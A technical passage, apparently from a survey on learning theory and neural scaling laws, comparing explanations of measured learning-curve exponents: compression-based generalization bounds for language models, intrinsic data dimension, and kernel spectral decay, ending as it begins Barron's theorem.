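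The moving target only partly explains why the bound fails to predict measured curves. Even with a fixed target, the bound shows only that some smooth target is very hard to learn. The relation between photographs and their labels need not be that target, and there is no reason to expect it to have bumps that match an infinite sequence of sample sizes.

Without smoothness, a fixed target can be even harder to learn. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that for any classification method and any sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, there is a distribution on which the method's excess error is above the sequence infinitely often. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) note that the distribution in such slow-rate results is the same for every sample size n.

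A distribution with a very slow learning curve is easy to construct. We list infinitely many inputs in order of falling probability, chosen so that all inputs after the nth have a total probability of 1/log₂(n+2). We set each input's label with one coin toss. A sample of n examples contains at most n different inputs, so the unseen inputs have a total probability of at least 1/log₂(n+2). Any method gets about half of them wrong, so the error is at least about 0.025 after a million examples and 0.0125 after a trillion.

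This construction works in one dimension, so low dimension does not guarantee fast learning. Learning can be arbitrarily slow even when the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the probability of each label is an infinitely differentiable function of the input, provided its derivatives can grow without limit towards one end of the interval. Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk (2005), in *Optimal global rates of convergence for nonparametric regression with unbounded data*, recall that no regression method has a guaranteed rate for all distributions either. A guarantee requires restricting the distribution, and if the restriction is smoothness, the rate depends on d again.

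Other restrictions can lead to very fast rates. Bousquet and colleagues cite proofs of exponential rates for kernel methods, which only reweight features chosen in advance, and for stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks. These proofs rely on margin assumptions, which require the classes to be well separated.

The constants in an exponential rate can still make it useless. Suppose the inputs fill the unit cube except for an empty gap between two classes, wide enough that a cube of side 1/2 around any input contains only inputs with the same label. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the nearest neighbour can give a wrong answer only if no training input falls in the smaller cube around the test input. That probability falls exponentially with n, as for the single unseen input. But each training input has only about a 2^(-d) chance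 or less of landing in the smaller cube. For the 32 by 32 colour image, with d = 3,072, the guaranteed decline in error begins only near n = 2^3,072. This would still count as exponentially fast learning under a theory that lets the constants depend on the distribution.

### Short descriptions

A useful guarantee needs explicit constants and a property other than smoothness. Bounds based on description length have both. Suppose some rule of at most b bits, such as a short computer program, labels every input correctly. There are fewer than 2^(b+1) rules of at most b bits. A rule with an error above ε agrees with all n independent examples with probability below (1-ε)^n, which is less than e^(-εn). The probability that at least one such bad rule survives is therefore below 2^(b+1) × e^(-εn). This drops to δ when the number of examples is

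n = ((b+1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, every surviving rule of at most b bits has error at most ε, except with probability δ. Bousquet and colleagues use the same argument to show that finite classes are learnable exponentially fast.

The input dimension does not appear in this formula. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, learning a 1,000-bit rule takes about 7,000 examples, whether the input has three coordinates or 3,072. Learning a Lipschitz target on the small colour image took 10^3,072.

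The learner does not need to know b. It can try the rules in order of description length and return the first one that fits the training set, so it only has to eliminate bad rules that are no longer than the true one. Its sample complexity is therefore proportional to the length of the true rule's description, however long the other available rules are. A learner with no preference for short descriptions could return any rule that fits, including one of the far more numerous long rules that memorise the training set and behave arbitrarily elsewhere.

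This result is consistent with the classical lower bound. A target with an independent bump in each of m^d cells typically takes about m^d bits to describe, one for the sign of each bump, so the formula also gives a number of examples proportional to m^d. Most smooth functions have no short description, even an approximate one, but the targets that matter in practice might.

Description length also helps explain why networks that can fit random labels can still do well on real ones. A model that reproduces n random binary labels usually needs about n bits, so the bound gives it no useful guarantee. A network with the same number of parameters trained on real labels may compress to far fewer bits.

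### Guarantees for language models

When outputs are noisy and the model does not fit them perfectly, a standard bound on the gap between test and training loss is

Δ × √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where Δ is the range of the loss and P(h) is a weight that the researcher assigns to the model h before seeing the data. If the weight halves with each extra bit of description, ln(1/P(h)) is essentially the compressed length of the model in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea to learners that return a probability distribution over models. The cost then depends on how far this distribution differs from the initial weights.

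In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, meaning bounds better than random guessing. They counted each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on one another, and extended the bounds to models with over 800 million parameters. But modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that a useful document-level bound therefore requires more than hundredfold compression, which severely degrades the model. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead of documents, which gives a far larger sample size.

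Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. The main term is now proportional to C, the compressed size of the model in nats per training token, where the earlier bound had the square root of C. For a model with one parameter per 20 training tokens, stored at three bits per parameter, C is (1/20) × 3 × ln 2, which they round to 1/9. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they estimate the terms of the bound as follows:

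| Source of the gap | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C times the loss of a random guess | 1.22 |
| Variation of the loss | 0.03 |
| Smoothing, which prevents very large losses | 0.47 |
| Rounding the parameters to three bits | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. A loss of 3.8 nats is like guessing among 45 equally likely tokens instead of 50,000.

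Finzi and colleagues also computed the bound for Pythia models, stored at four bits per parameter, on the Pile, the text collection used to train them. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly. The bound improved as the models grew, because the loss varied less and rounding harmed their performance less. The terms that depend only on C made up most of the bound and did not shrink.

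The guarantee applies only to a rounded and smoothed version of the model, and it covers only new draws of the next token in contexts from the training set. A new text consists mostly of new contexts, and text looked unlearnable because the number of possible contexts is enormous. A bound that keeps the contexts fixed does not address this problem. The document-level bounds do cover new documents, but they require much more compression.

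### Why compression does not give the exponent

Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model absorbs from its training text. Suppose a sender transmits the text to a receiver, and both train identical copies of a model as each token arrives. With an efficient code, each token takes as many nats as the model's current loss on it, so the length of the whole encoded text is the area under the training curve. Encoding the same text with the finished model would take only the final loss for each token. The difference between the two code lengths is the estimate of the information absorbed.

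If the excess loss falls as n^(-α), the absorbed information grows as n^(1-α), and the information per token falls as n^(-α). With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the information per token would be 0.26 nats after 10 billion tokens and 0.11 nats after 100 billion. For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues found that the absorbed information grew with model size to the power 0.5 ± 0.1. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.37 implies a power of 0.63, since data and model size grow in proportion here.

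This argument derives the compressed size from the learning curve, so it cannot explain that curve. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why the complexity is low. Even with the exponent 0.37 as an input, the gap they guarantee falls only as n^(-0.185), because the smoothing term depends on the square root of the complexity C.

Compressibility is also weak evidence that training is biased toward networks with short descriptions. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues found that larger models reach more compressed representations of the data and achieve better bounds. Such a bias would produce this result, but regularities in the data might make the models compressible without it. A direct test would check whether, among the many networks that fit the same training set equally well, training finds the more compressible ones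 more often than expected from their share of such networks.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. The bound holds for any language chosen before seeing the data, but a rule for recognising dogs might be short in one language and extremely long in another. If the rule is short in the language of a particular network architecture, an explanation must still identify which property of photographs makes that language suitable.

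A target with a fixed short description would not produce the measured exponents. If the description length b is constant, the guaranteed error falls as 1/n without noise and as n^(-1/2) with noise, while most measured curves in vision and language fall more slowly. An exponent α below 0.5 suggests that the amount a model can usefully learn keeps growing with the sample, roughly as n^(1-α). At α = 0.37, ten times as much text would contain about 4.3 times as much to learn. The compression bounds do not explain why this factor should be 4.3 instead of 2 or 9.

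## The view that the data have few intrinsic dimensions

Stone's lower bound assumes that the inputs fill a d-dimensional volume, but photographs do not. Setting every pixel at random produces static, and no realistic number of attempts would produce a picture of a dog. Suppose we photograph a printed letter and vary only its horizontal position, vertical position, size and angle. Those four numbers determine all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image. Varying the angle alone traces a curve through the 3,072-dimensional space, and varying all four numbers produces a four-dimensional set.

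Mathematicians call a smooth set of this kind a manifold. Near any of its points, it looks like flat space of some dimension k, called its intrinsic dimension. The surface of a globe, for example, looks like a plane up close, so its k is 2. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lie on or near a manifold whose k is far smaller than d. If so, the classical argument about gaps still works with k in place of d and gives a formula for the exponent.

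### From gaps to an exponent

On a k-dimensional manifold, the gaps between neighbours shrink as n^(-1/k), so copying the nearest example's output gives a squared error of order n^(-2/k). Fitting a linear function to neighbouring examples does better if the target is smooth. The error then comes only from the target's curvature and grows as the square of the gap, so the squared error is of order n^(-4/k). Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. These networks compute piecewise linear functions, so 4/k is a natural guess for their exponent.

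Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive the exponent 4/k for how error falls with the number of parameters M, not with the number of examples. They assume unlimited data and a network that can divide the manifold into about M regions and fit a linear function in each. The regions have width M^(-1/k), so the squared error falls as M^(-4/k). They expect this exponent for generic targets and a larger one for targets with a simple structure, so in general they claim an exponent of at least about 4/k.

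For data with k intrinsic dimensions, Bahri and colleagues prove that the average loss after training on n examples is at most a constant times n^(-1/k), which is a weaker result than a rate of n^(-4/k). Their theorem assumes that the network fits every training example exactly and that the network, the target and the loss are all Lipschitz. The error is then at most a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest training input, as in nearest-neighbour prediction, and the bound follows. To estimate the loss rather than bound it, they expand it in powers of that distance. The loss is zero at the training input and cannot be negative, so the expansion starts at the second power or later, and generally at the fourth if the network is an accurate piecewise linear fit. This gives n^(-4/k), which they expect for typical targets but do not prove. The constant in the theorem includes the Lipschitz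 constant of the trained network, so the bound weakens if networks become steeper as n grows.

Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Estimation of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved the statistical version for noisy outputs. For a target with s derivatives, the squared error of a suitable ReLU network falls as

n^(-2s/(2s+k)),

up to logarithmic factors. This is Stone's rate with k in place of d. They define k by counting how many boxes of side ε it takes to cover the inputs. If the count grows as ε^(-k), the set has dimension k. The definition also covers fractals such as the Koch curve, for which k is about 1.26. In the proof, a small sub-network approximates the target in each box, and only boxes that contain data need one. Nakada and Imaizumi also proved that no method can guarantee a better exponent for all such targets and input distributions.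 Their upper bound applies to the network with the lowest training loss in its class, which training may not find.

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, extended the upper bound to transformers, for s up to 1. The dimension d appears in their bound only as a multiplicative factor. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, obtained the same exponent for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, and called the result a conservative baseline.

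That last derivation also explains why the formulas for data and model size differ. With M active parameters, the error is roughly M^(-2s/k) + M/n, where the second term is the error from estimating M parameters from n examples. The sum is smallest when M is about n^(k/(2s+k)), which makes both terms of order n^(-2s/(2s+k)). For s = 2, the exponent is 4/k for model size and 4/(4+k) for data. The data exponent should therefore be smaller, but Sharma and Kaplan point out that it is slightly larger in almost all published measurements.

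### Experiments that control k

The cleanest tests use a teacher network with random weights as the target and train student networks to imitate it. Sharma and Kaplan let between 2 and 19 of the teacher's 20 inputs vary and held the rest at zero. They trained students of many sizes on unlimited examples, fitted the model-size exponent for each teacher and estimated k from the activations in the students' last hidden layer. Four divided by the exponent almost exactly equaled the estimated k and rose linearly with the number of varying inputs, though the estimated k was usually a little below that number. Sharma and Kaplan suspect that the estimator gives values that are too low or that random teachers are too simple to make full use of their inputs. When they changed the loss from the square of the error to its pth power, the exponent became 2p/k, as the derivation implies.

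Bahri and colleagues instead varied the number of training examples, for target functions with 2 to 9 inputs, and found data exponents close to 4/k. The formula works for smooth random targets when the inputs are evenly spread and low-dimensional, but photographs and text may not meet those conditions.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, came closer to real images by generating them with BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. They fixed all but a chosen number of these inputs at zero. The number of free inputs is an upper limit on k. They then trained a classifier to distinguish generated basenjis from generated beagles. At a fixed image size, the classifier needed more examples to reach a given test error as the number of free inputs rose from 16 to 32, 64 and 128. When they kept 128 inputs free and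 enlarged the images from 16 to 256 pixels on a side, the number of examples needed hardly changed, although d grew 256-fold. Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds coordinates but no information, so this is good evidence that a large d does not by itself increase the number of examples needed. The experiment does not test the formula 4/k, because Pope and colleagues compared the order of the curves and not their exponents.

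### Real images and text

Results on standard image sets are mixed. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Sharma and Kaplan found that the model-size exponent matched 4/k quite well. But even their smallest networks overfitted, and the power laws on three other image sets were less distinct. They cite others' measurements on stronger CIFAR-10 classifiers, which fit the formula with an exponent of about 0.5 and a k of about 8. Bahri and colleagues plotted 4/α against k on standard image sets, where α is the data exponent, and call the relationship "less clear" than in the teacher-student runs.

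For text, Sharma and Kaplan measured k in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, using the last-token activations from 10,000 different passages. They found k above 90, which puts 4/k below 0.045. The model-size exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues is well above that, as the inequality allows, but equality would require a k of about 53. Allowing for irreducible loss makes the match worse, because fits to the excess loss give data exponents between 0.16 and 0.6. The estimate of k also depends heavily on the sample, since the tokens of a single passage gave a k of about 7.

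Havrilla and Liao report much better agreement, with predictions within 0.02 of the measured exponents. They trained models of 125 million parameters on three text collections, estimated k for each and predicted the data exponent from 2/(2+k), the rate for s = 1. This result is hard to reconcile with the evidence for 4/k. For the data exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found, 2/(2+k) requires k = 19 and 4/k requires k = 42, so a measurement of k that supports one formula is evidence against the other. An error of 0.02 is also about a fifth of an exponent that small.

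### ImageNet, from measured k to predicted exponent

Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension k of real images from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In k dimensions, the number of points within distance r grows as r^k, so for large k the nearest few neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. The ratio of the second-nearest distance to the nearest exceeds t with probability t^(-k). Its median is 2^(1/k), which is 1.41 for k = 2 and 1.016 for k = 43. The estimate of k is the reciprocal of the average logarithm of such ratios.

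With 3 to 20 neighbours, this method gave 7 to 13 dimensions for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 coordinates. The formulas then predict these exponents for ImageNet:

| Formula | Assumptions | k = 26 | k = 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | Bahri and colleagues' theorem (upper bound on the loss) | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| 2/(2+k) | Noisy outputs, s = 1 | 0.071 | 0.044 |
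| 4/(4+k) | Noisy outputs, s = 2 | 0.133 | 0.085 |
| 4/k | Piecewise linear fit, no noise | 0.154 | 0.093 |

Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.35 for cross-entropy, while the formula using the input dimension d gave 0.000013. Replacing d with the intrinsic dimension k removes almost all of the discrepancy, but even the most favourable formula gives an exponent that is too low by a factor of two to four. This is a large error because halving the excess loss would take 91 times the data at k = 26 and about 1,700 times at k = 43, compared with 7.2 times at the measured exponent. Extra smoothness could make up the difference, since an exponent of 0.35 requires about 7 derivatives at k = 26 and 12 at k = 43, instead of about 40,000 at the full input dimension.

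The proposed mechanism is also hard to reconcile with such values of k. At k = 43, halving the gaps between neighbours would take almost nine trillion times as many images. Over the 32-fold increase in data that the ImageNet power law covers, the gaps shrink by only 12 per cent at k = 26 and 8 per cent at k = 43, yet the share of wrong top predictions fell by about two thirds. For shrinking gaps to produce the measured exponent, cross-entropy would have to fall as the 9th to 15th power of the gap, rather than the fourth.

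Sharma and Kaplan see this slow change as an advantage. They expect performance to improve smoothly while the resolution changes by a modest factor, so for large k a power law should hold over many orders of magnitude in model size. In their teacher-student runs, the logarithm of the model size needed to reach a fixed low loss grew roughly in proportion to k. But when the resolution barely changes, almost any smooth dependence on it looks like a power law, and the slope need not be 4/k.

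### How far to trust a measured k

Neighbour-based estimators assume that the data are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood. At high k, no neighbourhood is small. For example, if 1.2 million points fill a 43-dimensional unit cube, the typical gap between neighbouring points is about 0.72 of the cube's side.

Estimates also tend to be too low when k is high. Pope and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures of basenjis with 128 free inputs and got estimates between 20 and 32, the same as with 64. The generator may not use all its inputs, which could explain that result. It can't explain the result of another test, in which they added independent noise in 256 directions to CIFAR-10, guaranteeing a k of at least 256. The estimates were 20 to 28, only slightly above those for the clean images.

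Estimates of intrinsic dimension vary widely between methods, even for standard datasets. For CIFAR-10, the four estimators that Pope and colleagues compared gave 7, 11, 21 and 96, so the predicted exponent, 4/k, ranges from 0.04 to 0.57. Pope and colleagues preferred the method that gave 21 because it was the most accurate on images generated from ten free inputs. Nakada and Imaizumi used an estimator based on local linear fits and got 37 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10, so the dataset that is usually harder to learn got the lower estimate.

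*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) raises a more basic problem with estimates taken inside networks. A Lipschitz map cannot increase the dimension of a set; for example, it cannot spread a curve into a surface. The layers of most networks are Lipschitz, so the true k cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of both image classifiers and language models, so they do not track the true k even up to a constant bias. Schulte and Rügamer found that distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts in these layers, which pushes the ratios of these distances towards one and raises the estimates. The estimates closely follow a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

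This criticism applies directly to Sharma and Kaplan, who measured k in hidden layers. Pope and colleagues measured it on the images themselves, where the main concern is the bias at high k. Schulte and Rügamer show that the exact dimension of text is zero, because finite sequences from a finite vocabulary are isolated points. The formula 4/k then gives no exponent, because it divides by zero.

Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, found that the standard estimator fails completely on a task where networks add whole numbers modulo a prime. In the exact solution, the numbers become points that a group of rotations carries onto one another, so every point has the same pattern of distances to its neighbours. Each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is always one and the estimator has nothing to fit. Adding a little noise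 produces an estimate, but it depends on the size of the noise and does not converge. In one trained network, the estimate was 68 dimensions for points in a 64-dimensional space. The test loss fell exponentially as the network got wider, and a power law fitted clearly worse. This is a strong counterexample for algebraic tasks, but it is weak evidence about ImageNet because photographs have no such exact symmetry.

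### Dimension at a given scale

One reply to these objections is that learning depends on how the data look at the scale of the gaps between examples, not at infinitely small distances. Points scattered over a long, thin ribbon look one-dimensional until the gaps are smaller than the ribbon's width. A network can also stretch a thin direction until it matters at that scale, so a rise in the estimated dimension from layer to layer may reflect a real change.

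The same idea applies to data that lie only near a manifold. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, ignore a small fraction of the inputs and count the boxes of a given size needed to cover the rest. The data can then fill all d dimensions and still have a small effective k. For Gaussian data whose variance falls exponentially from one direction to the next, the effective k grows no faster than the square root of log n. If the variance falls as a power law, k can grow as a small power of n. The guarantee therefore remains useful at moderate sample sizes, but its exponent is no longer constant, and the guaranteed curve gradually flattens as k grows with n.

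Nakada and Imaizumi added weak noise in up to 100 directions to MNIST and trained on 100 to 500 images. The exponent fell only from 0.20 to 0.16, whereas their rate with s = 2 and k = 100 gives 0.04. This illustrates why scale matters, since noise this weak probably cannot be detected from so few examples. Bahri and colleagues found that input noise had a stronger effect on CIFAR-10.

Defining k as 4/α instead of using an estimator would give ImageNet 11 dimensions, but it would make the explanation circular. Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that their theory would be tautological without an independent measurement of k. Their inequality has a milder form of the same weakness. If extra structure in the target can account for any exponent above 4/k, only an exponent below 4/k counts against the theory, and an estimate of k that is too low could explain that. A test therefore needs a case where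 k is known. Kam and colleagues cite one from earlier work, a one-dimensional regression problem in which the measured exponent was 1 instead of the predicted 4.

### Other methods adapt to k too

Low intrinsic dimension helps many methods besides neural networks. Nakada and Imaizumi list kernel regression, Gaussian processes and nearest neighbours, whose error rates depend on the intrinsic dimension k instead of the input dimension d when the data lie on manifolds or similarly regular sets. They prove that networks also achieve such a rate on more irregular sets, such as fractals. In their simulation with 128 input variables and up to 300 examples, networks had a lower error than nearest neighbours and a kernel average. A small k that benefits all these methods cannot by itself explain why networks do better.

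Sharma and Kaplan offer a possible answer, because they treat k as a property of the task and the trained network as well as the data. A classifier can discard whatever does not affect the label, so the activations in its last hidden layer may have fewer intrinsic dimensions than the images. They cite evidence that better image classifiers have a smaller k in that layer. A method with fixed features cannot reduce k in this way. But if training produces the useful k, the geometry of the raw data is only part of the explanation, and a full explanation must also show how training finds such a representation.

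### The curse with k in the exponent

This view is strongest at explaining why the number of pixels hardly matters. It also roughly predicts which tasks need more examples. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of house numbers, all at 32 by 32 pixels. The sets with higher estimated k generally needed more examples, although some learning curves crossed when data were scarce. Pope and colleagues concluded that k matters but is not the only property that does.

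The number of examples needed still grows exponentially, but with the intrinsic dimension k instead of the input dimension d. If the exponent is 4/k, reducing the excess loss tenfold takes 10^(k/4) times the data. For ImageNet, that is about 3 million times at k = 26 and 56 billion times at k = 43, compared with about 720 times at the measured exponent. No method can avoid this growth for every smooth target, because Nakada and Imaizumi's lower bound applies to all methods. A k-dimensional set still has room for bumps of unknown sign, so faster learning requires a target with more structure than smoothness.

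Sharma and Kaplan built a teacher with nine inputs by adding three functions, each of which took three inputs of its own. The estimated intrinsic dimension k was close to nine, which for a generic target should give a model-size exponent of about 4/9. The measured exponent was close to 4/3, the value expected for a generic target with k = 3.

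## The view that the target depends on a few features

Sharma and Kaplan's nine-input teacher was easy to learn because each of its parts took only three inputs, although the data filled nine dimensions. More generally, the target may depend mainly on a few features, which are quantities computed from the input. The input can then have any number of dimensions, as long as most of them barely affect the output. How much this helps the learner depends on whether it must use features chosen in advance or can find its own.

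### Kernel regression

A kernel K(x, x') is a formula for the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for example, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training inputs, with weights chosen to fit the training outputs. An optional ridge penalty δ makes the function smoother but the fit less exact. Very wide networks, if initialised and trained in a particular way, behave like kernel regression with a kernel that depends on the architecture.

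Every kernel comes with its own list of features. We can write it as

K(x, x') = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x') + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x') + ...

where the functions φᵢ are the eigenfunctions and the positive numbers λᵢ, in falling order, are the eigenvalues. Each eigenfunction has an average square of one over the input distribution, and the average product of two different ones is zero. Two inputs count as similar if they agree on the features with large eigenvalues, which for common kernels are the ones that vary slowly across the input space. The features depend on the kernel and on the distribution of inputs, but not on the outputs, so training can only reweight them.

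The target is also a sum of these features, with coefficients vᵢ. The target's power in feature i is vᵢ², and these powers add up to the target's average square.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the test error of kernel regression, averaged over random training sets. An equivalent version appears in the work of Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*. It starts from the number κ that solves

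Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n.

The test error is then approximately

E₀ × (Σ (κ/(λᵢ + κ))² vᵢ² + noise variance),

where E₀ is a factor of at least 1 that accounts for overfitting.

The learner recovers a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of feature i. Without a ridge penalty, these fractions add up to n, so n examples are enough for about n features. κ acts as a soft threshold on the eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is nine times κ, the learner recovers 90 per cent of the feature, and 1 per cent of the feature's power remains as error. If the eigenvalue equals κ, 25 per cent of the power remains, and if it is a ninth of κ, 81 per cent remains.

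Unlike Stone's rate, this formula describes the typical error on one given target. It is not a theorem about realistic data. Bordelon and colleagues derived it in two ways, by approximating the effect of a single extra example and by using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Karkada and colleagues note that the conditions for it to be exact never hold in practice, but that its errors in experiments are small even at modest n.

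### From spectral decay to an exponent

If the eigenvalues fall steadily and there is no ridge penalty, κ is close to the nth eigenvalue. The learner recovers roughly the first n features, and the error is the power in the rest. Suppose the power in feature i falls as i^(-a), with a greater than 1. The error is then about

Σ (over i > n) i^(-a) ≈ n^(-(a-1)) / (a - 1),

so the data exponent is α = a - 1. With a = 2, twice the data halves the error. With a = 1.36 it takes about 7 times the data, and with a = 1.07 about 20,000 times.

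The learner never recovers the first n features completely, so they also leave a small error. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(-b), this error can shrink no faster than n^(-2b), and in the full result of Bordelon and colleagues, α is the smaller of a - 1 and 2b. The eigenvalues of these kernels have a finite sum, so b is at least 1 and the 2b limit matters only for very easy targets. A fixed ridge penalty has a larger effect because it keeps κ above roughly δ/n. The learner then recovers only about n^(1/b) features, and the exponent is divided by b. With b = 2, it recovers on the order of 100 features from 10,000 examples.

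The input dimension d no longer appears in the formula, but a can depend on it. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, studied random targets of known smoothness, sampled on a regular grid in d dimensions. The features are waves, and the number of waves with frequency below w grows as w^d, so n examples recover frequencies only up to about n^(1/d). For a target with s derivatives, the exponent is 2s/d, the classical rate without noise, unless the kernel itself limits the rate. With s = 1 and d = 3,072, this exponent corresponds to a = 1.00065. A fixed list of features therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality only if the target's power also falls much faster along the list than smoothness alone guarantees.

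Bordelon and colleagues also analyzed inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The features are then polynomials, and all features of the same degree share one eigenvalue. There are about d^j/j! features of degree j, so the learning curve falls in steps, one for each degree. For d = 3,072, the learner needs about 3,000 examples for the linear part of the target, 4.7 million for the quadratic part and 4.8 billion for the cubic part. In simulations with 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs, the error dropped sharply near 20 and 210 examples, the numbers of linear and quadratic features. Images vary far more in some directions than in others, which gives features of the same degree different eigenvalues and can smooth out the steps.

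### Predicting the curves of real images

Spigler and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks: telling odd from even MNIST digits and separating two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. The squared error fell with an exponent of about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The exponents were essentially the same for Gaussian and Laplace kernels, and when a classification method replaced regression. Both exponents are far above 1/d, which is 0.0013 for MNIST and 0.0003 for CIFAR-10. They are also below 0.5, the exponent guaranteed for targets in the kernel's own function space. In high dimensions, only extremely smooth targets belong to that space.

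To predict these exponents, Spigler and colleagues computed the similarities between all pairs of images in a large sample, extracted the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix and measured how much of the labels' power lay beyond the first n. This power fell with a = 1.36 on MNIST and a = 1.07 on CIFAR-10, which predicts exponents of 0.36 and 0.07. They call the agreement good, and it is for MNIST, where halving the error takes 6.9 times the data by the prediction and 5.7 times by the measurement. For CIFAR-10 the figures are about 20,000 and 1,000 times, because a difference of 0.03 in such a small exponent greatly changes the amount of data needed.

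They also estimated the intrinsic dimension from how fast the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks, and found about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. With these values as d in the formula 2s/d, the measured exponents require 3 and 1.75 derivatives respectively, instead of more than 150 in both cases. The two views are therefore compatible, since a low intrinsic dimension is one possible reason for the power to decay quickly.

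Bordelon and colleagues predicted the whole learning curve, not just its slope. On 8,000 MNIST images, their formula matched both kernel regression and a trained three-layer network. But the calculation used the images and labels of all 8,000 examples, including those in the test set. Such a prediction confirms that the error lies in the unlearned features, but it doesn't explain why the labels have so little power in those features.

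Karkada and colleagues came closer to an explanation by removing the need to compute the kernel's features numerically. They consider kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, which includes the Gaussian and Laplace kernels and those of wide fully connected networks. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the directions in pixel space along which the images vary independently, and the variance along each. Rescale the coordinate along each direction to variance one and call it zᵢ.
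2. Take products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates as the features. The first few Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² - 1)/√2.
3. Multiply the variances of the coordinates that appear in a feature, counting repeats, and then multiply by a constant that depends on the kernel and the degree. The result is the eigenvalue. With variances of 0.5 and 0.1, the feature z₁z₂ gets 0.05 times the constant for degree two, and the feature built from z₂² gets 0.01 times the same constant.
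4. Measure the power of the labels in each feature and put everything into the learning-curve formula.

The recipe is provably correct for Gaussian data in certain limits, such as a very wide Gaussian kernel. Karkada and colleagues found that it also works on CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN's house numbers and ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The tasks with real labels included distinguishing vehicles from animals and even house numbers from odd ones. For polynomial targets on the ImageNet images, the recipe predicted the number of examples needed to reduce the squared error to 0.5, including the constant factor. The predictions were poor when the same calculation assumed equal variance in every direction, so their accuracy depends heavily on accounting for the uneven variance of images.

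The method fails when the kernel is too narrow. It also fails on MNIST, whose main coordinates are far from Gaussian. For the Laplace kernel, the variance must also be spread over roughly 20 or more directions. Before making the successful predictions with that kernel, Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the images' variances and made their lengths equal.

This work also suggests why Spigler and colleagues saw the same exponent with two different kernels, a result they could not explain. If the features are nearly the same polynomials for every kernel of this type, the labels' power falls in a similar way along each kernel's list of features. The recipe does not determine how fast the power falls, so the rate still has to be measured. Karkada and colleagues estimated the labels' power from 80,000 labelled images.

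Recent work also covers training time and model size. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, calculated how the error changes during training when the eigenvalues follow a power law. The learner learns features with large eigenvalues first, and with noisy training the test error eventually rises again, so stopping early can help. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, measured which eigenvalues drive learning in small Llama 2-style language models and in networks that predict the next pixel of an image. Learning moved to smaller eigenvalues as training went on, and it moved further in larger models. Networks with frozen features stalled where others kept improving. These measurements suggest that a fixed list of features is an incomplete model of a trained network, though they do not concern the number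 of examples.

### Barron's theorem

A network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of H units, each of which applies a simple function to a weighted sum of the inputs. If training adjusts the weights inside the units as well as those in the final sum, the features themselves change. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, showed how much this can help. His theorem uses the Fourier transform of the target f, which writes f as a sum of waves. The constant C_f is the sum of the waves' amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency:

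C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

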